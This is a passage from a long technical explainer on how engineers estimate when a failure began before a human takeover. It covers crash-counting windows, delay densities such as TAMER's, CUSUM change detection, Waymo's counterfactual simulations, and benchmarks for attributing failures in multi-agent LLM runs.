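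Tesla uses a shorter window in its statistics. In its 2020 Impact Report, Tesla said that it counted any crash that happened within 5 seconds after Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched off. A news article, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, quotes a similar five-second rule for a later system, FSD (Supervised). Tesla says this rule captures crashes in which the driver disengages the system or it "aborts on its own shortly before impact".

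Suppose that three crashes are serious enough to count under either rule and differ only in when the system switched off:

| System switched off | Counted if it must be on at impact | Counted with 5 seconds | Counted with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s before the crash | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 s before the crash | No | No | Yes |
| 40 s before the crash | No | No | No |

The same three crashes give a total of zero, one or two, so crash rates based on different windows are not directly comparable, even when they use the same criteria for injuries and damage.

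NHTSA investigated 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot switched off on average less than one second before the first impact. The crashes caused 15 injuries and one death, as Fortune (2022) reported. The average doesn't give the time for each crash, but if it is an ordinary mean, the 16 times add up to less than 16 seconds, so at most three of them can have been longer than 5 seconds. Tesla's 5-second window would then have covered at least 13 of the crashes, and NHTSA's 30-second window would have covered all of them.

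Neither window is an estimate of when the failure began. In a later analysis of Autopilot crashes, NHTSA worked out how long the hazard had been visible before impact in 109 cases. It had been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, or 54%, and for less than 2 seconds in only eight. A system that gives up control in the last second may already have been failing to respond for some time, but the crash counts once in the statistics however long the failure lasted.

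For the same reason, counting a crash does not assign fault for it. NHTSA's order exists to identify crashes that deserve a closer look and to help the agency find safety defects. The order counts a system as "engaged" even if it rejected the driver's attempt to switch it on. A crash 20 seconds after a rejected attempt could therefore be reportable, although the system never controlled the car.

A crash can also fall outside the window even though the system contributed to it. In the table's third case, the system might have left the car in a dangerous position 40 seconds earlier, and the driver might have spent that time trying to recover. To attribute a crash, an investigator has to establish what the system and the driver did, and when, whether or not the system switched off within the 30-second window.

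## The view that the time of failure should be estimated with its uncertainty

Latency differs from one takeover to the next, so the third rule gives each earlier step a probability that the failure began there, rather than moving every failure back by the same amount. It then divides the blame among the steps in proportion to those probabilities. An engineer using this rule might record that the drifting robot most likely began to fail at step 40, and probably between steps 38 and 41.

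Take again the three latencies of 10, 20 and 60 steps. Suppose an engineer knows that they are equally common, but not which one applies to a new takeover. The chance that an action was already part of the failure then depends on how long before the takeover it came:

| Steps before the takeover | Latencies that reach back this far | Chance that the action was failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10, 20 and 60 | 100% |
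| 11 to 20 | 20 and 60 | 67% |
| 21 to 60 | 60 | 33% |
| More than 60 | None | 0% |

If the engineer has to label every action as good or bad, the sensible cut-off is 50%, which marks the last 20 actions as failing. The best fixed window for these latencies was also 20 steps, so using the probabilities does not improve the labels here.

Uncertainty estimates help when a training method can use them directly. A modified version of Sirius could give the actions from 21 to 60 steps back two-thirds of their normal weight, because each has a two-thirds chance of being sound. An investigator can also see from the table that one failure in three began 60 steps back, which a 20-step window would miss.

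The engineer can get the probabilities from how long people usually take to respond, from signs of trouble in the run, or from both.

### TAMER: dividing the blame by the likely delay

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A person watches the controller and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The controller learns to predict the feedback each action would receive, and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback.

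If the controller acts several times a second, the trainer can't respond to one action before the next begins. TAMER therefore has to match each key press with a slightly earlier action. It assumes the press refers to a single action and calculates how likely each recent action is to be that one.

For this it uses a delay density, f(x), a curve whose area between two delays is the probability that the trainer's delay fell between them. If an action began b seconds before the feedback and ended a seconds before it, its credit is

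credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

The credits of all the candidate actions add up to 1. When TAMER adjusts its predictions to the feedback, it weights each action in proportion to its credit.

As an example, Knox and Stone plot a gamma density, a curve that rises quickly and then tails off, with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. They don't say whether 0.28 is a scale or a rate, and statisticians use both. If it is a scale in seconds, the average delay is 2.0 × 0.28, or 0.56 seconds. If it is a rate per second, the average is 2.0 / 0.28, or about 7 seconds.

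The first reading fits the density's origin. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to research on how quickly people respond in visual search tasks, and Knox and Stone reproduce a graph of such response times that runs from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. With 0.28 as the scale, the density is

f(x) = (x / 0.28²) × e^(−x / 0.28)

and the probability of a delay longer than x seconds is

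(1 + x / 0.28) × e^(−x / 0.28)

We can treat the takeover at step 60 as negative feedback. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so step 40 covers the time from 2.0 to 1.9 seconds before the takeover.

| Steps | Time before the takeover | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Before 40 (sound) | More than 2.0 s | 0.6% |
| 40 (onset) | 1.9 to 2.0 s | 0.2% |
| 41 to 49 | 1.0 to 1.9 s | 12% |
| 50 to 59 | 0 to 1.0 s | 87% |

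The last ten steps receive about 87% of the blame, but the robot was already well off course by then, so those actions are more consequences of the drift than causes of it. Step 57 alone receives 13%, about 55 times as much as step 40. TAMER also excludes delays under 0.2 seconds, because nobody responds that fast, but this only lowers the share of the last ten steps to about 85%.

The result is poor because this density describes how long people take to react to something they can already see. Oversight latency also includes the time before the drift becomes visible, which is 0.6 seconds in the example, and any time the supervisor spends waiting for the robot to recover. An engineer needs a density for the whole latency to estimate the time of onset.

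TAMER assumes that feedback has a single target, which also suits a key press better than a takeover. All 20 drifting actions were failing, but the formula divides one unit of blame among them. It also assigns that unit when the supervisor took over as a precaution and nothing had failed. Knox and Stone accept that the single-target assumption will sometimes be wrong, but they expect little harm because the credit still spreads over several recent actions.

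Knox and Stone tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds. For this task they used an even density from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which in the robot example would put all the blame on steps 54 to 57. Nineteen people trained controllers, which on average earned more total reward over 20 attempts than two versions of a standard reinforcement learner. They report no Mountain Car results without the delay density, so it's unclear how much the density contributed.

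### DQN-TAMER: feedback that arrives a move late

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when a learner ignores the delay. The controller had to find its way through a maze on an 8-by-8 grid. A program played the human observer, approving of each move that brought the controller closer to the goal and disapproving of the rest. In the delayed condition, 30% of the feedback arrived at once, 60% arrived one move late and 10% arrived two moves late.

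The simplest learner added the observer's feedback to its reward as soon as it arrived. Without a delay, it did better than a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learner that received no feedback from the observer. With an average delay of only 0.8 moves, the two performed about equally. Feedback that arrives one move late counts for or against the next move, which may go in the opposite direction.

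DQN-TAMER, the method that Arakawa and colleagues propose, learns two separate estimates. Q predicts the reward from the task and H predicts the observer's feedback. The controller picks the action with the highest value of

α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a)

where the two α values set how much each estimate counts. α_h shrinks during training, so the observer's influence gradually fades. To learn H, the method assumes that delays of zero, one and two moves are equally likely.

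That assumption was wrong, because a delay of one move was twice as common as no delay. DQN-TAMER still learned well and outperformed the other methods, both in the maze and in a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. This suggests that a rough delay density can be good enough, but the error was mild, since the assumed range of zero to two moves was right and the average was off by only 0.2 moves. The comparison with the simplest learner also doesn't isolate the effect of the density, because DQN-TAMER differs from that learner in keeping the two estimates separate as well.

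### CUSUM: finding the change in the log

A delay density does not include information about what the robot was doing before the takeover. Change-point detection uses this information by searching a series of measurements for the moment when their pattern changed. One widely used procedure is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for monitoring industrial production.

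For each reading x, CUSUM compares how probable the reading would be in a failing run and in a sound one:

ℓ = log [ p(x | failing) / p(x | sound) ]

The result is positive if the reading fits a failure better. CUSUM adds these values to a running sum that can't fall below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ℓ(t))

While the robot behaves well, most values are negative and the sum stays near zero. After the failure begins, the sum tends to climb. The procedure raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, h, and estimates that the first failing step was the one after the sum was last at zero.

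Suppose the log holds the distance, in millimetres, that the robot moved sideways off its path during each step. The readings average 0 when the robot is sound and 2 when it drifts. In both cases, they follow a normal distribution with a variance of 2, a standard deviation of about 1.4. The formula for ℓ then reduces to x − 1. With invented readings and a threshold of 5, the calculation runs as follows:

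| Step | Reading x | x − 1 | Running sum | Chance that the failure began here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 11% |
| 38 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 39 | −0.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 8% |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 41 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 20% |
| 42 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 43 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 3% |
| 44 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.4 | Under 1% |

The alarm comes at step 44, 16 steps before the supervisor took over. The sum was last zero at step 39, so CUSUM correctly places the onset at step 40. This is partly luck, because if the reading at step 39 had been 1.3, the sum would not have returned to zero there and the estimate would have been step 38.

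CUSUM itself gives only a single step, but the same values also yield the probabilities in the last column. For each candidate step s, add up ℓ from step s to step 44 and call the total T(s). The chance that the failure began at step s is then proportional to

(chance of s before seeing the readings) × e^T(s)

The probabilities in the table are based on an equal prior for each of the eight steps. Step 40 is the most likely point of failure, but its probability is only about a third, while steps 38 to 41 together have 81%.

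A lower threshold detects drift sooner but causes more false alarms. With a threshold of 2, the alarm would have come at step 41. But a single reading of 3 millimetres would also trigger it, and a sound robot produces a reading at least that large about once every 60 steps, or every 6 seconds. In general, a threshold of h guarantees an average of at least e^h steps between false alarms. Detection in this example takes roughly h steps, because the sum rises by an average of 1 per drifting step. Raising the threshold to 10 guarantees an average of at least 37 minutes between false alarms, but detection then takes about a second.

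When the log records a takeover, an investigator can ignore the threshold and look at where the sum began its final rise. If the sum was close to zero at the takeover, this measurement shows no sign of a failure, and the supervisor may have acted as a precaution. Neither a fixed window nor TAMER's formula can show that there was no sign of a failure.

This works only if the log contains a measurement that changes when the failure begins, and the engineer knows how its readings are distributed in both successful and failing runs. Logs of successful runs can supply the first distribution. The distribution for failing runs is harder to find because robots fail in many ways, so engineers may have to use the smallest change they would want to detect instead. If a failure builds up gradually, the early readings still look normal and the estimated time is too late. The basic procedure also treats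 the readings as independent, although a robot's movement in one step often resembles its movement in the previous step.

With AI agents, there may be no measurement from which to estimate the time of failure. If an agent makes a wrong decision at step 7 that only becomes visible at step 50, the steps in between may contain nothing that a running sum could detect.

### Echo: learning from the end of the segment

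A controller could instead learn to recognize failure from examples. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Echo* with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and plans 60 actions at a time. They add two numbers to each planned action: a stop signal, which indicates whether the robot should end the task, and a failure signal, which indicates whether something has gone wrong. A high failure signal with a low stop signal means that something has gone wrong but the robot may still recover.

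Marking the onset of every failure by hand would take a lot of work, so the researchers use only what the takeover tells them, which is that the robot was failing at the end of the pre-intervention segment. If a block of actions ends before the takeover, it gets no failure label at all. If it extends past the takeover, the positions before the takeover get 0 and those after it get 1. Echo averages the signal over the block, so with n actions left before the takeover and a block of H actions, the robot learns to give a failure score of

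1 − n / H

Suppose the drifting robot plans in blocks of 20 steps. The block starting at step 40 ends at step 59, just before the takeover, and gets no label. The block starting at step 45 has a target of 0.25, and the one starting at step 50 has a target of 0.5, which is Echo's threshold for a failure.

This design keeps part of the fixed-window rule. The target always reaches 0.5 at half a block before the takeover (30 actions with Echo's real blocks), however late the supervisor was. But Echo leaves the earlier actions unlabelled, whereas a fixed window would count them as good. If the images at step 42 resemble those from the last moments of other failed runs, the trained model can give them a high failure score even though nobody marked them. The estimated onset could then differ from one takeover to the next.

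Liu, Fan and colleagues report accuracy scores that average 88% to 92% across individual moments on five real tasks. The scores measure whether the robot can tell an ongoing task from a final success or a final failure, and trouble that the robot could still recover from counts as ongoing. A high score therefore doesn't show that the failure signal rises near the onset, and the paper doesn't test whether it does.

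The signals seemed to improve the robot's work. Echo scored higher than the same model without the signals on all five tasks, with 30 trials of each model per task. It averaged 8.33 points out of 10 at putting a flower into a vase, compared with 5.67 for the other model. On a capsule toy machine, the scores were 8.57 and 8.40, a difference within the margin of error. Both models copied the same successful and recovery actions, but not the actions before a takeover.

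In another test on the flower task, the researchers prevented the signals from influencing the robot's actions, and its score fell almost to that of the model without signals. They also varied the number of final failures in the training data but kept the pre-intervention segments the same, so it is still unknown how much the robot learned from those partly labelled segments.

### Where the delay density comes from

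A delay density has to be assumed or estimated, and one that suits one task can be badly wrong for another. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people trained a controller to play the Atari game Bowling. The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin it concerned.

TAMER's gamma density assigns less than 1% of the credit to delays of 2 to 4 seconds. A uniform density that extends back 4 seconds assigns more than half of the credit to those delays, and controllers trained with such a density performed better. The comparison was small, with nine trainers using the uniform density and eight using the gamma. But the trainers' delays were so far outside the gamma density's range that this mismatch is a convincing explanation for the difference in performance.

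Other researchers have still reused the gamma density in new settings, such as spoken feedback in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Jain and colleagues, 2024). In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) consider the question of which density is best largely unexplored.

Widening the density is safe only up to a point. In the robot example, a uniform density from 0.2 to 4 seconds is in effect a 4-second fixed window that divides the blame equally. It gives step 40 about 2.6% of the blame, 11 times its share under the gamma density, but it also puts 53% on steps 20 to 39, when the robot was doing nothing wrong.

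A defender of the rule can reply that every way of back-dating a failure depends on some belief about the delay. Using a fixed window means assuming that every supervisor is equally late, which is a stronger assumption than using any spread-out density requires. Engineers can also measure the delay in their own setting by staging failures with a known starting point, as the researchers did in the tunnel study, and timing how long supervisors take to respond. Others have measured takeover times in vehicles in a similar way. A density estimated from these measurements would still need updating when the supervisors change, because experienced people in the tunnel study gave the robot more time than novices did.

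Zhu and colleagues instead learn from many takeovers which earlier actions were undesirable, without assuming a delay density.

A clear change in the readings from the run can also make up for a poorly chosen density. In the CUSUM example, the eight candidate steps started out equally likely. If the engineer weights them by TAMER's gamma density instead, step 40 is still the most likely at 34%, and step 41 rises from 20% to 28%. The gamma density on its own gave step 40 only 0.2% of the blame. Without such readings, the estimate depends entirely on the density, and the engineer could not tell from the log that the density was wrong.

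## The view that the failure lies at the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome

The first three rules locate a failure by when the supervisor took over, how long people usually take to respond, or when the readings changed. Timing alone can't show that an action caused the failure. Suppose the robot in the example also jerks sideways at step 35 and recovers at once, before the drift begins at step 40. A 30-step window would count the jerk as part of the failure along with the drift, although the run would have gone just as badly without the jerk.

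The fourth rule relies on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. An investigator works out whether the run would have succeeded if the controller had acted correctly at a given step. For a takeover, the investigator can work out whether the controller would have failed if the supervisor hadn't acted. If correcting a step would have made the run succeed, engineers also know of a repair that would have worked, which they can't learn from any measure of delay.

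### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition for AI agents. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistaken action at step t, replace it with a correct one, keep everything before it and adjust what comes after. Call the new run τ(t). The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

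or the earliest mistake whose correction turns failure into success.

Suppose the drifting robot hits a post at step 63, and would have missed it by starting to steer back at any step up to 50. Correcting any of the 11 steps from 40 to 50 would have prevented the collision. A correction at any of steps 51 to 59 would have come too late, and at step 39 the robot was doing nothing wrong. The decisive step is therefore step 40, the earliest of the 11.

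*HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defends taking the earliest step because the later ones are consequences of it. The robot needed to steer back at step 50 only because it had been drifting since step 40. An engineer who fixed only its behaviour at step 50 would have a robot that still drifts and then recovers. The latest qualifying step is also worth recording because it is the supervisor's deadline for taking over. A takeover at step 60 would have been too late to prevent this crash.

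The definition requires the original action to be a mistake. The robot's choice of path at step 30 was sound, but a wider path would have happened to clear the post. Without this requirement, the robot's choice would become the decisive step, and the blame could move back to the start of the run. Someone therefore has to judge which actions were wrong before testing whether correcting them would have changed the outcome.

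Which step the rule identifies also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the harmless jerk at step 35 decisive, because a run that goes perfectly from step 35 onwards also avoids the drift at step 40. Zhu and colleagues instead let the controller redo the later steps, so correcting the jerk does not change the outcome if the robot still drifts at step 40. Their version fits the purpose of the rule better.

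This view can leave a failure with no decisive step. Suppose an AI agent misreads a price at step 7 and uses the wrong exchange rate at step 20. If the agent would still make the second mistake after the first was corrected, correcting step 7 alone doesn't prevent the failure. Correcting step 20 alone doesn't prevent it either, because the price is still wrong.

### Removing the takeover in simulation

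In the original example, the supervisor takes over at step 60 and the robot doesn't crash. The run succeeded, so it has no decisive step under the formal definition. To apply the rule, an investigator first has to work out what the controller would have done without the takeover.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, does this for its test cars. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the procedure:

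1. The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. It runs the software version that the car was using at the time on the recorded sensor data.
2. It compares the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the paths never overlap, there is no contact.
3. If they do overlap, a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision replaces the other road user's recorded movement.
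4. If the two still touch, the event counts as a simulated contact. Waymo estimates its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The test driver takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. In a simulation without the takeover, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives straight through it, whereas a real driver would probably have slowed down.

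The paper covers 6.1 million miles with test drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles there from January 2019 to September 2020. It counts 47 contacts, however minor, of which 18 happened and 29 occurred only in simulation:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| At an angle, such as when turning or crossing | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
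| Other | 2 | 4 |

The simulations suggest that test drivers had mostly been preventing collisions with vehicles that were turning or changing lanes. The actual contacts alone would suggest that the main danger was instead being hit from behind, as happened in all 14 real rear-end contacts. Five of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag deployed or would have been expected to, were simulated.

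Less than 0.1% of disengagements led to a simulated contact. Since there were 29 simulated contacts, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or over 1,000 for each contact that a test driver prevented. Waymo counted every switch to manual control, and very few had to do with safety, so this ratio doesn't mean that the drivers were overcautious. But it does show that recording a failure at every disengagement would be misleading. However, a car can drive badly without hitting anything, so a takeover with no simulated contact may still have followed a failure.

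The simulated road users are the weakest part of the method. Waymo based its models on real collisions and near-collisions, but each model always responds the same way to a given situation, whereas real people vary. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the front one brakes to a stop. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay of r seconds, the gap shrinks by 15r metres. A driver who responds in 0.9 seconds stops 1.5 metres short, while one who takes 1.1 seconds hits the car in front. If 30% of drivers need more than a second, the simulation should give a 30% chance of contact, but a model with a single response time predicts either contact or no contact.

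Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a range of responses is possible and say they chose single responses for transparency and simplicity. They call the simulations informative but not definitive, and expect future models to change some results. Their models are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check whether the simulated drivers are more alert than real ones.

Even a perfect simulation of this kind would show only whether the takeover prevented a contact, not which of the car's earlier actions was at fault. Waymo comes closer to identifying the faulty action when it reruns the same scene with changed software to see whether the change helps.

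Waymo's safety case now rests much more on driving without a test driver, where there are no such takeovers to remove. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had covered over 220 million miles by March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. That comparison avoids simulated road users, but it measures only the rate of crashes, so it doesn't show where the failure lay in any of them.

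### Who&When: asking people and models for the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent AI systems. The tasks are real-world questions, many of which require searching the web. A program assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system designed by people, and have up to 130 steps.

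Three experts labelled which agent was at fault, which step was decisive and why the failure occurred. They first divided the logs among themselves and marked the labels they were unsure of. They then discussed every uncertain case until all three were persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they relabelled cases where they found a problem.

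Labeling the logs took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels. They judged what a correction would have done without testing it, and they knew that every run had failed, so hindsight may have influenced them. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts looked for the most severe one, which isn't necessarily the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome.

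Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, could find the same steps. They gave it the whole log at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or in halves, so that it repeatedly chose the half containing the error. These are the results when the model also had the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
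| Whole log at once | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeated halving | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Without the correct answer, all three methods did worse than random choice on the short logs. The step-by-step method had the best average across both settings and both kinds of log, at 14.2%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

The models were better at finding the approximate location of the failure than the exact step. In the long logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the label 43% of the time. It also named the right agent in more than half of all cases. An engineer with many failed runs could use these results to find the weakest agent in a system, even though most of the steps the models identified are wrong.

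### The best results of late 2026

Newer methods do much better, partly because they trace how an error spreads through a run. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model map which steps used the output of earlier ones. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces their causes and effects, and picks the one whose correction would most plausibly have prevented the failure.

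In one example, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12. Another agent misreads it at step 16 and leaves out *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system answers five instead of six. The method correctly chooses step 16, because the ranking at step 12 is correct and the answer at step 19 only repeats the error.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final answer, following the points where one agent handed work to another or reused another agent's information. It shows the model mainly the steps connected in this way.

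Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, address the tendency to place failures too late. After an early mistake, an agent may produce a series of error messages and failed retries that look worse than the mistake itself. Their method gives each step i an error score S(i), based on a language model's internal representation of the step, and then adds some of the later evidence:

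new score = S(i) + γ × B(i)

B(i) is the average score of later steps, weighted by how strongly each depends on step i, and γ sets how much of B(i) is added to step i's own score. Suppose a wrong click scores 0.5 and the failed retry that follows scores 0.7. If the retry is the last step and γ is 0.5, the click's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and the retry's stays at 0.7, so the method correctly selects the click.

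Some recent general-purpose models also do fairly well without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted several of them to find the failing step. The table gives the share of exact matches with the Who&When labels:

| Source | Model | All logs | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
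| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | – | – |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.7% | 54.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.2% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | – | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The test conditions differ, so small gaps in this table mean little. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did not, and they tested on only half of the logs after using the rest to set up their method. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test on 28 long logs, in which case Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.6 Terra by one log.

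The method contributed to the best result. With GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 52.7% of logs, compared with 17.9% when the same model read the whole log at once.

Failures in long runs remain hard to locate. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' method found the exact step in only 23.6% of cases when it was not given the correct answers. It came within five steps in 36.2%.

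The highest figure, 80.3%, comes from Deng and colleagues' test on 300 text logs from Who&When Pro. Researchers built this benchmark by deliberately inserting errors into runs, so they knew where each one was. But GLM-5.2 already scored 69.7% there when it read the whole log at once, almost four times its score on the original benchmark. Much of the difference must therefore come from the benchmark. The inserted errors may be easier to spot, the labels are more certain, and for some logs the scoring accepts more than one answer.

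A model may also hold more information about the failure than its answer shows. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small language models, which are the numbers the models compute while reading a log. With one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. But the classifier learned from labelled logs, so it may partly have learned where the annotators tended to place the failure.

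### DoVer: changing the suspected step and running it again

Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the long Who&When logs and considered the label uncertain in 14.

In nine of the 14, the log contained several separate attempts at the task. In one case, the system made four plans in turn, and each failed. It first tried to find a web page by scrolling, then by using a calendar. Each of these attempts had its own error, and correcting either error could have led to success. The earliest-step rule would place the failure in the first attempt, although the system abandoned that approach and its final answer came from a later one.

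In five cases, it was unclear which of two agents was at fault. In the calendar attempt, the planning agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting this. In seven cases, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems.

If those seven labels are wrong, a method that always found the true decisive step would match at most 22 of the 29, or 76%. The models also scored lower when the labels were uncertain. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, and GPT-4o found it in 44% and 24%.

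The prompts in the original test also contributed to the low accuracy. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short version of the annotators' instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy on the long logs rose from 6% to 24%.

Their main proposal is to test a suspected step instead of arguing about it. DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", splits a failed log into its separate attempts and has a language model suggest the faulty step in each. It then rewrites the plan or an instruction at that step, restores the system to that point and lets it continue. DoVer runs each change three times and sorts the results into four groups:

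- **Validated:** at least two of the three runs succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but at least two carry out the change and get more than 20% further through the task.
- **Refuted:** at least two runs carry out the change but get no more than 20% further.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else, usually because the agents didn't carry out the change.

The published logs contained only the agents' messages, which aren't enough to restore a run, so Ma and colleagues collected new failures on the same tasks and on some easier ones. Across 234 tested attempts, DoVer validated 49 suspected steps, partially validated 16, refuted 46 and was inconclusive on 123. The validation rate was 35% on the easier tasks and about 16% on the Who&When tasks.

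A rerun can refute a plausible reading of a log. In one case, the model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, and the agent did so, but the run still failed. The agent had already opened the file in the original run, so the suspected step couldn't have been the cause.

In one inconclusive case, the correction was to scroll straight to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive. More than half of the tests were inconclusive, partly because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. When that happens, the test gives little evidence about whether the suspected step was decisive.

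### When the same rerun gives different results

An AI agent can act differently each time it starts from the same point, so a rerun may succeed by luck. Suppose an agent makes its decisive mistake at step 11, and restarting it from any of the first ten steps succeeds 20% of the time without a real correction. An investigator who tests each of those ten steps once has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Blaming the earliest step whose rerun succeeded would then place the failure too early.

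Requiring two successes out of three, as DoVer does, lowers the chance of a false result for each step from 20% to about 10%, but over ten steps the chance of at least one false result is still about 67%. DoVer reduces this risk by testing one suspected step per attempt rather than every step in the log.

A better measure would compare the corrected reruns with ordinary ones:

effect of step t = P(success after correcting t) − P(success after restarting at t unchanged)

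The decisive step would be the earliest mistake whose correction clearly raises the probability of success. But by the usual statistical standards, telling a 40% success rate from a 20% one takes about 80 reruns with the correction and 80 without it, so three reruns can establish only large effects.

Doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the work of testing every step. An investigator who restarts a 100-step run once from each point has to redo 5,050 steps, or 15,150 with three restarts from each point. Zhu and colleagues reduce this work by finding a successful run of the same task and testing only the places where the failed run departs from it. This works only if the controller sometimes succeeds, and they drop any task for which they can't find both a success and a failure.

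Several corrections may still pass the test. Ma and colleagues found that different changes could each repair the same failed task, so they measure whether a repair works rather than whether it matches a single labelled step. When several steps qualify, Deng and colleagues' method selects the one that explains the failure most directly and has the best evidence, even if an earlier step also qualifies.

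Conversely, DoVer could refute a step that was a mistake and contributed to the wrong answer. In the example of the misread price and the wrong exchange rate, correcting only the price would never fix the answer if the agent kept using the wrong rate in every rerun. To find this out, an investigator would have to correct both steps together, and a 100-step run has 4,950 possible pairs.

Many failures can't be rerun. A software agent can restart from an earlier state only if the system saved it, and adding the ability to save states took Ma and colleagues considerable engineering work. Nobody can restore a road to the moment before a crash, so an investigator has to rely on a simulation and its assumptions about how the other drivers would have reacted.

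## How long supervisors of vehicles and robots take, and how much this varies

Setting a fixed window requires a typical latency, while estimating a delay density requires the full distribution of latencies. Researchers have timed thousands of takeovers that might provide this data, but most started the clock some time after the failure began.

### Where the clock starts

The drifting robot gives a different delay for each starting point. Suppose that it had also sounded an alarm at step 50:

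| Clock starts at | Step | Time until the takeover at step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Onset of the drift | 40 | 2.0 s |
| First visible sign | 46 | 1.4 s |
| Alarm | 50 | 1.0 s |

Only the first of these times is the oversight latency. An engineer who dated the start of the failure to the alarm would leave half of the failing actions unmarked.

Most vehicle research measures response time from an alarm called the takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take control back from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10%. Some studies instead measure the time until the driver's hands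 return to the wheel, which usually happens sooner.

A silent failure triggers no takeover request, so researchers have to stage the failure and measure response time from its planned onset. On real roads, the log may record only the switch to manual control, not when the failure began.

### Responses to a takeover request

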